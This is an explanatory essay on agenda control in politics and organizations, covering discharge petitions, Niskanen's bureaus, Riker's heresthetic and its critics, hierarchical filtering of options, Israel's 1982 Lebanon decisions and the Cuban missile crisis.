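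In September 2025 Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, opened a petition to force a House vote on a bill to release the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. The Denver Gazette (2025) reported that the House Oversight Committee released 33,000 files of its own hours later, and that a White House official warned Republicans that helping Massie would be "a very hostile act". House leaders were still keeping the bill off the floor. In November the petition reached 218 signatures, Congress passed the bill overwhelmingly and President Trump signed it.

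Massie thought the department had not fully complied, and started a second petition. The new bill would let victims, state attorneys general and members of Congress sue the US attorney general over withheld records. According to ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026), all 214 Democrats signed the petition, along with four Republicans who were about to leave the House. The House passed the bill 419 to 4 on 1 December 2026 (Backus, *Full list of House Republicans who voted against Epstein files bill*, 2026).

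Around 200 Republicans therefore voted for a bill that they had not been willing to force onto the floor. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders can block only what the majority opposes. The departure of all four Republican signers also suggests that signing harms members with a future in the party. But the vote doesn't prove that the others had wanted the bill all along. Some may have preferred to avoid the question, and the leaders helped them by blocking the bill. Once it reached the floor, these members may have voted yes because a public no would have looked worse.

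Leaders have recently lost this kind of control unusually often. By May 2026, a record eight petitions had reached 218 signatures in the current Congress, according to Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026). JD Supra's *Discharge Petition* attributes the increase to a very thin majority and a divided Republican party. Another petition, on the Dream Act, which would protect some undocumented immigrants from deportation, was one signature short in early September, Manríquez (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

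A bill that gets past one set of gatekeepers may still be blocked by the next. Of the eight successful petitions that Axios counted, only the first Epstein petition had produced a law by May. Several of the other bills had passed the House and stalled in the Senate, and Speaker Mike Johnson had shut down one petition, on proxy voting for new parents, after it had the required signatures.

Leaders can also respond to a discharge petition with a competing proposal. In May 2026 Democrats started a petition for a bill that would let more combat-injured veterans collect both retirement pay and disability benefits in full. Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) reports that weeks later Republicans proposed a package that combined the bill with other veterans' measures and paid for it by cutting benefits for tinnitus and sleep apnea. The package stalled,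 and the petition reached 218 signatures in September. The petition included its own rule for debating the bill, so its backers also took over the power to set the terms of the vote.

### A bureau with one budget

The economist William Niskanen applied the idea of a single offer to government departments in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He argued that a bureau offers the legislature a whole year's activity for a whole year's budget, rather than selling its services at a price per unit. The bureau also usually knows far more than the legislature about what the work costs.

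Suppose a legislature values the first mile of a new road at $100,000 and each further mile at $1,000 less than the one before, while every mile costs $50,000. The legislature would do best with about 50 miles, which cost $2.5 million and are worth about $3.75 million to it. But the bureau offers only 100 miles for $5 million, or no road at all. The whole road is worth about $5 million to the legislature, so it has no reason to refuse, although the last miles are worth almost nothing. The bureau has doubled the size of the project, as the superintendent did when the fallback was zero.

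Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to a bill Congress was considering in 1976, which would have required federal programs to be reviewed from a base of zero at least every five years in order to cut waste. They warned that it could strengthen the agencies whose work Congress wanted to continue. If the alternative to an agency's proposal is no budget at all, a busy committee may approve more than it would if the fallback were last year's budget.

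Miller and Moe note that Niskanen's critics have most often attacked his assumption that officials want the largest possible budget. Officials may prefer slack resources, for example. But an official who wants a small program or a particular contractor could use a single offer in the same way. The more serious weakness is that the legislature in the example never asks what 50 miles would cost. The bureau relies on its sponsor not knowing about the cheaper plan or not having time to demand it. A sponsor can remove much of this advantage by asking for the price of several plans, if someone outside the bureau can check the figures.

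## Riker's heresthetic: adding a new issue to split a majority

Superintendents, committee chairs and bureaus have special rights, such as the sole right to propose. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, was more interested in people who have no such right and expect to lose. He called their craft heresthetic, from a Greek verb for choosing. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) contrasts heresthetic, which means arranging the situation so that people willingly accept the result, with rhetoric, which means converting them by argument.

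In *The Heresthetic of Local Government Amalgamation*, Drew, Endo and Noguchi sort Riker's devices into agenda control, voting (including strategic voting) and the control of dimensions. An issue dimension is a standard by which people compare options, such as cost, national honour or legality. A politician who is losing an argument about cost can try to shift it to legality.

Nurmi (1983), in *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession*, explains that a loser can unseat even a Condorcet winner by adding a new dimension. Looking for a better option on the existing dimensions works only if some option can already beat the winner. Riker admitted that the two strategies are hard to tell apart in practice.

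### Five ministers and a bridge

Suppose five ministers are deciding how much to spend on a new bridge. Dina, Erik and Farah want to spend $60 million, while Gus and Hana want $20 million. If the budget is the only question, $60 million beats every other figure.

The draft plan also gives 50 per cent of the work to local firms, a share nobody has discussed. Gus knows that members of the majority disagree with each other about it. He proposes cutting the budget to $40 million and raising the local share to 80 per cent. Each minister prefers the plan closer to their ideal, and one percentage point matters as much to each of them as $1 million.

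| Minister | Ideal budget ($ million) | Ideal local share (%) | Distance from the draft (60, 50) | Distance from Gus's plan (40, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 60 | 10 | 40 | 72.8 |
| Erik | 60 | 50 | 0 | 36.1 |
| Farah | 60 | 90 | 40 | 22.4 |
| Gus | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Hana | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |

Gus's plan wins 3 to 2, although nobody's ideal has changed. Farah still wants to spend $60 million, but she accepts less in return for more local work.

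The trick can easily fail, though. If Farah cared half as much about each percentage point, her distances would be 20 from the draft and 20.6 from Gus's plan, so she would stay with the majority. Dina and Erik can also win her back by offering $60 million with an 80 per cent local share, which all three prefer to Gus's plan. Gus therefore needs the meeting to end before they think of this offer, or a rule that bars further amendments.

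The ministers could also vote on the budget first and the local share afterwards. They would then choose $60 million and 80 per cent, and Gus would get no cut in the budget. Drawing on work by Kenneth Shepsle, Nurmi argues more generally that voting on one dimension at a time can produce a stable result where a free choice among combinations would not.

Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, a new option can split a group even more simply. In one of Nurmi's examples, one option has four supporters and its rival has three. A supporter of the rival introduces another option that attracts two of the four, and the rival wins with three votes.

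### Choosing a president in 1787

Riker's 1984 article examines how the Constitutional Convention chose a method for electing the president. The delegates voted by state, and early in the summer they voted 8 to 2 for election by the national legislature, as the Virginia delegates had proposed. Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson of Pennsylvania wanted a president who would be independent of the legislature. But they could not get popular election adopted, and the proposal lost 9 to 1 in July. Riker estimates that no more than about 20 of the 42 delegates in Philadelphia ever favoured it at one time.

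Part of their campaign was ordinary rhetoric, such as Morris's warnings about "cabal and corruption" if legislators chose the president. But on 17 July the delegates also made a series of motions that Riker considers heresthetic. The draft gave the president a single seven-year term. Houstoun of Georgia moved to postpone discussion of the term's length, and the delegates then removed the ban on a second term by 6 to 4. McClurg of Virginia next proposed that the president serve "during good behavior", in effect for life, and Morris seconded him. The motion lost 6 to 4, but it left supporters of legislative election with an awkward choice. A president who could seek re-election would have a reason to court the legislators, and the obvious ways to prevent this were a single term or a job for life.

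James Madison noted at the time that many who voted for McClurg's motion probably wanted to alarm the supporters of legislative election. He later added that only three or four delegates really favoured a president for life. The motion carried four states, which required at least ten delegates' votes, so Riker concludes that at least six voted against their true preferences. This is unusually good evidence that politicians attempted such a manoeuvre. Riker also suspects that Morris planned the whole sequence, but concedes that nobody can verify this.

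Election by the legislature was still the leading proposal in late August, when one of its supporters, John Rutledge of South Carolina, raised a new issue by proposing that the two houses elect the president in a joint ballot. This would have deprived the small states of the separate check they had just won through equal representation in the Senate. The motion passed 7 to 4 and revived the summer's worst quarrel, between large and small states. Morris took advantage of this split to propose electors again, and his second attempt ended in a tie. The question then went to a committee made up mostly of his allies, who designed the electoral college. Their plan gave small states extra weight and let electors meet in their own states, which spared distant delegations the cost of travel. The convention approved it 9 to 2.

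Riker argues that Rutledge's motion created a majority cycle. Legislative election had beaten electors in July, the joint ballot beat separate voting by the houses in August, and electors tied with the joint ballot. His evidence is weaker here than for McClurg's motion, because one of the three votes was a tie, the votes took place a month apart, and several delegates had gone home in between. But the winning coalition clearly combined people with different aims, since some wanted an independent president and others wanted to protect small states.

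### Freeport, nerve gas and school aid

Riker opens *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) with the 1858 debate at Freeport, Illinois, between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, who were competing for a Senate seat. Lincoln asked whether the people of a federal territory could lawfully exclude slavery before it became a state. Answering no would hurt Douglas in Illinois, while answering yes would hurt him among southern Democrats, whose support he needed to become president. Douglas answered yes and kept his seat. In 1860 the Democrats split into northern and southern wings, and Lincoln won the presidency.

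The question probably did not cause the split. Douglas had given the same answer before Freeport, and he had already angered southern Democrats by opposing a proslavery constitution for Kansas. Lincoln would still have won a majority in the electoral college even if everyone who voted against him in 1860 had backed a single opponent. A united Democratic party might have attracted more voters, but the Freeport debate offers no evidence of that.

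Another chapter is about Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington state. In 1970 he wanted to stop the Pentagon from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa through his state. Senators from elsewhere had little reason to care about the route. Magnuson linked the shipment to talks about returning Okinawa to Japan, which the Senate had asked to be consulted on. He could then present a vote against the shipment as a defence of the Senate's authority over treaties, and the Senate sided with him.

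The case supports Riker only if some senators switched sides to defend that authority. A vote total can't show why senators voted as they did. Some may have feared the gas, and others were already angry with President Nixon for sending troops into Cambodia that spring.

The school-aid bill that failed after members adopted the Powell amendment fits the theory most neatly, because desegregation divided northern and southern Democrats who could agree on federal aid. Riker first suggested that the bill failed because of either a natural majority cycle or strategic voting by opponents of aid, who supposedly backed the amendment to make the bill unacceptable to southerners. He later dropped the cycle and revised his estimates of members' preferences. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers have since offered another explanation.

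They can disagree because the votes fit more than one explanation. A member who disliked both segregation and federal aid could sincerely vote for the amendment and then against the bill. A member who cared nothing about segregation and only wanted to kill the bill would have voted the same way.

### Mackie's re-examination

Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, argues that manipulation of dimensions is too rare, too mild and too easily remedied to matter much for democracy. He re-examined Riker's main cases, including the Powell amendment and Lincoln's election. The chapter *More of Riker's cycles debunked* begins with the supposed cycle at the 1787 convention.

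*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) reports that Mackie concludes in every case that the manipulation did not happen or that the evidence for it is very weak. Mackie accepts that politicians try to manipulate agendas, but he thinks nobody has shown that they succeeded, because other professional politicians are too shrewd to be fooled. Dowding disputes much of the theory in Mackie's book but considers its case studies the best part. He also relays critics' complaint that Riker's school had found only about a dozen examples in nearly 3,000 years of politics.

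The Powell amendment supports Mackie's argument but also reveals a gap in it. Members can respond to strategic voting by voting strategically themselves, and Mackie calls his chapter on the case "Assuming irrational actors". But, as Miller noted, northern Democrats could have angered their constituents by voting against the amendment. A new issue can therefore split a majority even when its members fully understand the tactic, if they have to vote in public.

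Mackie also finds a tension between Riker's claim that votes do not reveal what people want and a manipulator's need to have a good idea of what they want. Both can be true if politicians learn about each other's wishes in other ways, such as through conversation. Still, the need for this knowledge helps explain why manipulation might rarely succeed. Gus needed to know Farah's views on local firms, and if he had misjudged them, he would have lost again.

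Drew and colleagues respond to such criticism by arguing that an idea can be sound even if Riker got some of the facts wrong. This is a fair defence of the mechanism, since the example of the five ministers does not depend on historical facts. They add that masters of heresthetic are so rare that statistics may not detect their influence, but statistics would also fail to detect it if it did not exist.

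Nurmi had raised a similar problem twenty years before Mackie. In Riker's theory, stability lasts until somebody finds the right new issue, so it is hard to imagine a change of rulers that would contradict the theory. Nurmi also warned that theorems proving manipulation is possible do not show that it is common.

Riker's evidence shows that politicians attempt the manoeuvre, but Mackie's work makes it doubtful that any of the famous attempts changed the result. Neither man's cases show how often it works in ordinary meetings, where the participants may have had little time to prepare.

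### Do the preferences really stay the same?

Riker's distinction between heresthetic and rhetoric depends on preferences staying fixed. Drew and colleagues write that a skilled practitioner reframes an issue so that latent preferences come to mind. If Farah had always cared about local firms and would have ranked the two plans the same way a week earlier, then Gus won by offering her a new plan without changing her preferences.

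But suppose she had not been thinking about local firms at all. A week earlier she would have chosen the draft for its larger budget, and after Gus speaks she chooses his plan. She may have long sympathized with local firms, but Gus has changed how she ranks the plans, as a persuasive speaker does.

One could rescue the distinction by saying that the options changed while Farah's preferences stayed the same. Dowding reasons similarly about an example that Mackie took from the economist Kenneth Arrow. A woman prefers cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, which would mean surrender. If hot war becomes impossible, she prefers disarmament to cold war. Dowding argues that she is consistent because disarmament no longer means surrender. Similarly, Farah might say that she is now comparing a bridge built largely by local firms with one built half by outsiders.

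But the same argument applies to ordinary persuasion. An engineer who convinces a mayor that a new bridge will last longer changes what "replacement" means to her without changing her wish for a durable bridge. If preferences are deep wishes of this kind, much of rhetoric doesn't change them either.

The distinction is clearer if we define preferences as rankings of fully described options. Offering Farah a new combination is then heresthetic, telling her a fact she did not know is persuasion, and getting her to give more weight to a fact she already knew is an effect of presentation. A researcher could tell the three apart by asking people to rank the fully described options before anyone speaks. Historians rarely have such rankings, so they can seldom tell which of the three occurred.

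Even Riker's best example mixes rhetoric and heresthetic. At the start of the Constitutional Convention, Roger Sherman of Connecticut called a president independent of the legislature "the very essence of tyranny". By September he was defending the electoral college because it would make the president independent. Riker attributes this reversal to both rhetoric and heresthetic and calls it "a remarkable instance of persuasion".

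Ryan (2004), in *The policy sciences and the unmasking turn of mind*, criticizes Riker for treating appeals to fairness as mere attempts to add a dimension. Ryan points out that insincere appeals to fairness would be useless if nobody sincerely cared about it. Likewise, in the bridge example, Gus could not have split the majority if Farah had been indifferent to local firms. A new issue can therefore still be relevant even if it helps the person who raises it.

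### Leaders who use side issues

Riker mostly wrote about losers, but leaders can also add issues to build or keep a majority. Hixon and Marshall (2007), in *Agendas, Side Issues and Leadership in the US House*, argue that party leaders add unrelated material to bills to win over moderates. Leaders can concede less this way than by moving the bill towards the centre. The strategy requires moderates' preferences on a second dimension to differ from those of other members, and Hixon and Marshall found that they do. This shows that the strategy is possible but doesn't prove that leaders use it. They illustrate the strategy with a 1997 emergency spending bill.

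Keeping a divisive issue out of party politics can be just as useful. In *Populism, Heresthetics and Political Stability*, Nagel (1993) argues that Richard Seddon used heresthetic devices to hold New Zealand's Liberal majority together. Seddon's party dominated a system with few institutional barriers to change, where social choice theory would predict frequent turnover. Alcohol was one threat to the party's unity, and in 1893 prohibitionists and regular Liberals ran separate tickets in Christchurch and Auckland. Local polls on liquor licences let voters settle that question without changing the government. Nagel thinks Seddon's methods let the majority get its way, so he does not regard heresthetic as inherently undemocratic.

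### An extra row in a memo

An advisor can use the same device by adding a criterion to the table comparing options in a memo. Ryan describes an official who opposes an invasion, senses that he is in the minority and asks whether the country should invade with or without UN support. Suppose five of seven ministers favour invading, but two of the five would rather stay out than go without the UN. If UN support is unavailable, the official can turn a 5 to 2 majority for invasion into a 4 to 3 majority against it by adding a row to the memo that states this. He does not have to recommend anything or write anything false, but he needs to know those two ministers' views, and his plan may fail if someone proposes waiting for a UN vote.

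A new criterion may attract less suspicion when it comes from a seemingly neutral source. Drew and colleagues recount Riker's story of a "non-political friend" who raised a partisan issue through a lawsuit, which made the manoeuvre look less political. They think Australian state governments had a similar purpose when they used panels with "Independent" in their names to promote council mergers. A civil servant who prepares a memo for ministers may have the same advantage.

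The choice of criterion also matters. Drew and colleagues note that opponents of council mergers can check efficiency claims against data but find it harder to refute vague benefits of "scale", such as better regional leadership. They offer this as advice to reformers but do not test it, and the mergers they discuss in New South Wales were largely unsuccessful. They also warn that people can weigh only a few issues at once, so if an advisor adds too many criteria, readers may ignore them all.

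## Options filtered through a hierarchy or decided in small steps

Most leaders who read option memos, such as presidents and mayors, decide alone rather than by vote. Officials below them have usually compared some options and dropped others before the leader sees any. The political scientist Thomas Hammond argued in *Agenda Control, Organizational Structure, and Bureaucratic Politics* (1986) that an organization chart therefore works much like a voting agenda. Bendor and Hammond later summarized this argument in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) by saying that the structure affects "who compares what with what", so different structures can produce different policies.

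### One set of options, two charts

Suppose four engineers each propose a different plan for a town's ageing bridge: repair it, replace it, run a ferry instead, or close the crossing. Two department heads, Ines and Jon, each receive two of these proposals and send the better one to the mayor, who chooses between the two she receives.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
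| Mayor | replacement | ferry | repair | closure |
| Ines | repair | ferry | replacement | closure |
| Jon | replacement | ferry | closure | repair |

The town could group the engineers by whether their plan keeps a bridge, or by how much it costs.

| Grouping | Ines compares | Jon compares | Finalists | Mayor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge or no bridge | repair, replacement | ferry, closure | repair, ferry | ferry |
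| Cheap or expensive | repair, closure | replacement, ferry | repair, replacement | replacement |

Both rows have the same people, preferences and four options. Under the first chart, the mayor never sees her favourite because it goes to the department head who prefers repair. Looking ahead would not change this, since Ines ranks the ferry above replacement and has no reason to send replacement up. If she ranked replacement above the ferry, she would send it up to stop the ferry, and both charts would lead to a new bridge.

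The chart affects the mayor's choice only because the list of proposals is incomplete by the time it reaches her. She can avoid this by asking both department heads for every proposal they received, but reading them all takes the time that the departments were supposed to save her.

In *The Impossibility of a Neutral Hierarchy*, Hammond and Thomas (1989) concluded that it is generally impossible to design a structure that has no effect on policy. An organisation chart does not change the mayor's decision if the department heads rank the options as she does, because her favourite then wins every comparison. But no chart is neutral for every set of preferences the officials might have. A chart's effect on a decision is therefore poor evidence that somebody rigged the chart, since any other chart would have favoured some option too.

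Bendor and Hammond quote Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 US defence budget, which described this effect. One proposal would have replaced the army, navy and air force with separate commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. The dispute between the air force and the navy over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or sea would have moved inside the all-out war command. The air force's internal dispute about tactical and strategic aircraft would have become one between two commands. Schilling did not expect the reorganization to end either dispute, but it would have changed which one reached top officials.

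The mayor may not solve the problem by appointing a department head who agrees with her. In the simplest models of delegation, a leader should choose the agent whose views are closest to her own, but *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* finds that this rule can fail when the agent has subordinates, because controlling them takes effort and the agent never controls them completely.

### When the chief approves what she cannot check

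A chief who sees every option may still know too little to choose among them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over a decision. In the paper's model, a chief and an official each try to find out how several projects would turn out. If the chief succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the official succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because it is better for her on average than doing nothing, and she might pick something worse if she chose without information. The official then has real authority, even though the chief could have overruled him.

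Suppose the mayor's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the engineer's favourite is worth 50 to her on average. She has a 20 per cent chance of learning enough to choose, and he has an 80 per cent chance. She can expect 20 from her choices and 32 from his, or 52 in all. If she studied harder and raised her chance to 50 per cent, she could expect 70, provided he worked as hard as before. But he has less reason to investigate when she is more likely to overrule him, so in the table his chance also falls to 50 per cent. The figures don't account for the time she spends studying.

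| Value to the mayor of the engineer's favourite | Mayor informed 20%, engineer 80% | Mayor informed 50%, engineer 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 62.5 |
| 90 | 77.6 | 72.5 |

Closer attention pays when the engineer's aims are far from hers. When they are close, it gives her more control and a worse result.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that raise a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded chief, an urgent decision and multiple superiors. They mention outside thesis jurors who wait for the finished document before getting involved and then usually have to accept it. An official whose aims differ sharply from his chief's also has a reason to hold back facts that would help her investigate.

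If she fears that one of the projects would do real damage, she can protect herself without mastering the subject by refusing to approve anything until the official shows that his proposal is not that project. This works only if he can give her evidence she can check.

### Officials who design the options

Officials can also influence a choice by putting more work into the options they like. *Stacking the Deck* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1987) starts from studies suggesting that officials with a strong sense of mission bias the design of programmes so that a superior is more likely to choose the kind the officials want. The town's engineer might spend six months on the repair plan and an afternoon on the replacement plan. The mayor would then see both plans, but the repair plan would be much better prepared.

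The remedy depends on what the official wants. In the first model he cares only about his mission, and the superior regains control by rejecting poor proposals and listening to other specialists. In the second he cares only about his budget, and she does better by setting up rewards before he starts looking for options. In the third he cares about both, so she combines rewards with a final review. A mayor who expects bias can therefore do something about it even if she can't design a bridge, as long as she has other specialists to turn to. This puts her in a stronger position than a legislature facing a bureau's single offer.

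In foreign policy, Nixon received almost all his information on policy problems through his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. Maoz considers this arrangement convenient for an adviser who wants to define the problem himself. When several people report to a leader, they are more likely to offer competing accounts.

Bendor and Hammond are fairly optimistic about presidents who pay attention. A wide network of contacts can alert a president to a problem, and he can then learn about it and order officials to produce more alternatives. They cite Kohl's (1975) test of several models, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

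They add that officials have the most influence over a president who does not realize he is ignorant. Open bargaining would expose their influence. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the chief knows exactly how little she knows and approves the proposal anyway. Her awareness changes nothing unless she also has time, a rival source of information or a way to demand proof.

### Cutting a decision into steps

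Each of these chiefs faces a single choice. An adviser whose whole plan would be rejected may instead ask for a small part of it, then another.

Suppose a new bridge would cost $100 million and be worth $70 million to the town, so the mayor would refuse it. The engineer instead asks for $20 million for foundations and later for $20 million for piers. If the mayor agrees to both, finishing the bridge will cost another $60 million, which is less than the $70 million it will be worth. She should now finish it, although the project as a whole was a mistake, because she can't recover the first $40 million. The two payments have changed her alternative from never starting the bridge to abandoning it partly built.

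This trick works on a single leader with a perfectly consistent ranking, but the engineer needs her to consider only the next bill until she has spent at least $30 million. After the first payment, for example, she should still stop, because the remaining work costs $80 million and the bridge is worth $70 million.

Maoz separates rational from nonrational manipulation of advisory groups. Rational manipulation works on members who choose consistently by their own preferences, as when a chair exploits a majority cycle. Nonrational manipulation relies on how people respond to an adviser's presentation of a problem, including their tendency to judge each step without considering where it leads. He compares short-sighted choice to an auction for a dollar in which the two highest bidders both pay but only the highest wins the dollar. Raising the bid by a few cents always looks better than losing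 the money already offered, so both bidders can end up paying more than a dollar.

People seldom seem to look ahead even in simpler settings. Maoz cites experiments on voting agendas in which only about 30 per cent of choices were strategic.

### Israel's invasion of Lebanon

Maoz's main example of a decision cut into steps is Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon. He draws on histories by Ze'ev Schiff and Ehud Yaari and by Avner Yaniv. The army had a plan, called Big Pines, for a large invasion. Ministers discussed it at an informal session on 20 December 1981, and a majority flatly rejected it. In January the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, reached an agreement with the Lebanese Christian leader Bashir Gemayel that set out the political goals of an invasion.

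Supporters of an invasion then tried to get the cabinet to approve one on any scale, but failed on 28 January, twice in March and again on 11 April. At the April meeting the ministers did authorize a large air strike on bases of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). According to Maoz, Sharon and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, hoped that the PLO would respond by shelling villages in northern Israel and that this would persuade the doubtful ministers. The PLO did not shell the villages. On 10 May a majority backed a limited plan, but seven of the eighteen ministers opposed it, including both of Begin's deputies, and the government shelved it.

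In June, after gunmen shot Israel's ambassador in London, the cabinet approved a limited operation, but the army went much further. On 21 and 22 June, despite a ceasefire, Sharon ordered it without cabinet approval to improve its positions along the road from Beirut to Damascus and on the edge of West Beirut. Many Israeli soldiers were killed or wounded. When the ministers found out, they ordered him to cease fire, and he refused. By the time they met on 24 June, the operation was nearly complete. They approved the rest of it, and the army finished two days later.

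The ministers had seen the full plan six months earlier, so ignorance of it cannot explain why they gave way. Maoz notes that the head of military intelligence and leaders of the opposition Labor Party suspected manipulation all along. But in June the ministers lacked timely news of what the army was doing. On 24 June the advance was already under way and people had already died in it, so the ministers could only choose whether to stop it.

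Sharon changed the fallback by moving troops, which an adviser who only writes memos could not have done. The cabinet's failure to enforce its own order mattered at least as much as the size of each step. The failed attempts from January to May are closer to an adviser's situation, and they show how long a divided cabinet could hold out against smaller requests.

### Did anyone plan it?

Maoz warns that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to say credibly why each member of a group acted as he did. Israeli courts later faced the same problem in the Lebanon case, when Sharon sued for libel over a 1991 article in Haaretz. In it, the journalist Uzi Benziman wrote that Begin knew full well that Sharon had deceived him about the war.

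Haaretz wanted to rely on a lecture by Avigdor Ben Gal, who had led the army's northern command. Sharon insisted that Ben Gal testify in person, and in June 1997 Ben Gal contradicted his own lecture, J. Weekly reported. The court ruled that year that the paper had enough evidence to conclude that Sharon misled Begin about his objectives, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. Sharon's lawyer replied that nobody had shown that Begin knew of any deception. The supreme court rejected Sharon's appeal in 2002 without settling what Begin knew. It treated Benziman's sentence as an opinion held in good faith rather than a statement of fact, according to Globes' *Sharon loses appeal in defamation case against "Haaretz"*.

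A series of small steps towards disaster does not by itself show that someone planned it. In 1996 Greece nearly went to war with Turkey over the uninhabited islets of Imia, and the outcome hurt the Greek decision-makers themselves. *The Inherent Limits of Organizational Structure and the Unfulfilled Role of Hierarchy* attributes the escalation to piecemeal reactions by different parts of the Greek administration, and to the failure of anyone higher up to intervene.

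The evidence for a plan is stronger in Lebanon because Big Pines had been drawn up, and the cabinet had rejected it, before the army took the later steps. This makes drift less likely, although armies prepare many plans and a war can widen without anyone intending it. Who manipulated whom is less clear. Maoz describes Begin and Sharon as manipulating the cabinet together in April, while Benziman describes Sharon as deceiving Begin. Both could be right if Begin wanted his ministers to accept a limited war and did not realize in June that Sharon was fighting a larger one.

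## Organizational routines and the options in the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy could not get the option he first wanted. On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet crews were preparing nuclear missiles. Kennedy spent the following week in secret meetings with a group of advisers known as ExCom. He was first drawn to a quick air strike on the missiles, but the Air Force offered a much larger attack and could not promise that it would work. He chose a naval blockade instead.

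The political scientist Graham Allison made this episode famous with a 1971 book. He and the historian Philip Zelikow later rewrote it using secret recordings of the White House meetings. In the revised edition, *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow, 1999), they concede that the new evidence shows several of the original explanations were wrong.

### Allison's three models

Allison's Model I treats a government as one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. On this view, Kennedy chose the blockade because it showed firmness while leaving the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down.

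Model II treats a government as a collection of organizations, each with its own plans and routines. Leaders can choose only among actions that some organization already knows how to carry out. In Allison's example, the Russian army of 1914 could mobilize fully or not at all, so the tsar could not order a partial mobilization, which might have looked less threatening. Model II therefore covers an earlier stage than Hammond's theory of hierarchy, in which organizations develop the capabilities that make an action an option.

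Model III treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different posts. Each official sees a different side of the problem and pushes for what he thinks is right, and the outcome may be one that none of them intended. The model's best-known prediction is that "where you stand depends on where you sit", so a general will favour force and a diplomat talks.

### Six courses of action

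Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, lists the six courses that ExCom considered:

- do nothing
- put diplomatic pressure on the Soviet Union
- approach the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, in secret
- invade Cuba
- launch an air strike limited to the missiles
- blockade the island

The advisers dropped the idea of approaching Castro because he did not control the missiles. They set invasion aside as a first step because it would still be possible after any of the other options. Kennedy had no interest in doing nothing or in relying on diplomacy. That left the air strike and the blockade. Military planners had so far played little part in narrowing the options.

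Allison argued that Kennedy's position left him no real choice but to reject the two peaceful courses. He had publicly promised to act if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, congressional elections were weeks away, and he said he feared impeachment. Krasner replies that another president in the same office could have accepted those risks. *Policy Perspectives on National Security and Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Redd and Mintz, 2013) reviews a theory that would explain the early rejection of these options more simply. It holds that leaders first discard any option that would hurt them politically, whatever its other merits, and then weigh the rest. If so, the decision-maker may narrow the options more than any advisor does.

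### The air strike the planners offered

The armed forces already had an air attack plan for Cuba, Oplan 312, and two invasion plans. In late August, before anyone had found the missiles, Kennedy ordered the Defense Department to study ways of destroying any site in Cuba that could launch a nuclear attack on the United States. His order mentioned a "pinpoint attack". General Walter Sweeney's Tactical Air Command then revised the air plan in detail.

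Oplan 312 came in five versions with different sets of targets. Allison and Zelikow's account of the first three shows how the strike grew.

| Version | Main targets | Planners' reason |
|---|---|---|
| I | missiles and suspected nuclear stores | these were the immediate threat |
| II | also bombers and MiG-21 fighters | they could bomb Florida, which had weak air defences to the south |
| III | also anti-aircraft missile sites | they could shoot down the attacking pilots |

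By 18 October Kennedy's senior advisers agreed that version III was the smallest workable strike. As new photographs revealed more targets, the number of sorties (single missions by single aircraft) rose within a week from 194 to between 350 and 500.

Even this attack might leave some missiles intact. The planners counted a target as covered when they had a 90 per cent chance of destroying it, and raising that chance would have taken a disproportionate number of aircraft. Suppose there are 20 missiles and the attackers have an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two missiles survive, and the chance of destroying all 20 is only 12 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attackers would need a 99.5 per cent chance of destroying each one. An equally effective second attack would raise the chance of destroying all 20 to 82 per cent, but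 a surviving missile might be launched before the second attack arrived.

On 21 October General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that a strike could at best destroy "90 percent of the known missiles". Kennedy said the next day that he had not really given up on a quick strike until that meeting. The estimate was only one of his reasons for giving it up. He also feared that the Soviet Union would retaliate against West Berlin and that allies would blame America for starting a war.

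### What the tapes changed

Allison's first account made the planners look more careless. In it, an old plan and a misleading classification apparently removed an option that the president wanted, a limited strike. As Krasner summarizes it, the Air Force had no plan for such a situation and fell back on one for a large strike accompanying an invasion. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a limited strike would hit them all. The following week, civilian experts found that the missiles were not really mobile.

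The 1999 edition describes a separate air plan that officers had been revising for weeks, partly on Kennedy's orders. It also gives better reasons for the change in the second week. Once Kennedy announced the blockade, low-flying aircraft could photograph the sites closely, and the Air Force could crowd fighters into Florida without revealing a secret. The Soviets could still move the missiles in perhaps 48 hours, but American aircraft could track them. On 25 October the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reported that a few aircraft now had "a fair chance" of destroying them.

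The first week's estimate therefore seems to reflect caution under secrecy more than a clerical mistake. Part of Allison's argument still holds, because the planners chose the definition of success and the method of calculation, which, according to Allison and Zelikow, Kennedy and his advisers only "dimly understood".

Two other stories of organizations frustrating the president also have less support now. One is Allison's original suspicion that the Navy disobeyed Kennedy's order to move the blockade line from 800 to 500 miles from Cuba. According to the new edition, McNamara resisted the change, but Kennedy overruled him and the line moved. Moving it probably prevented an attempt at dawn on 24 October to stop a Soviet ship carrying missiles, hours before the White House learned that the ship had turned back.

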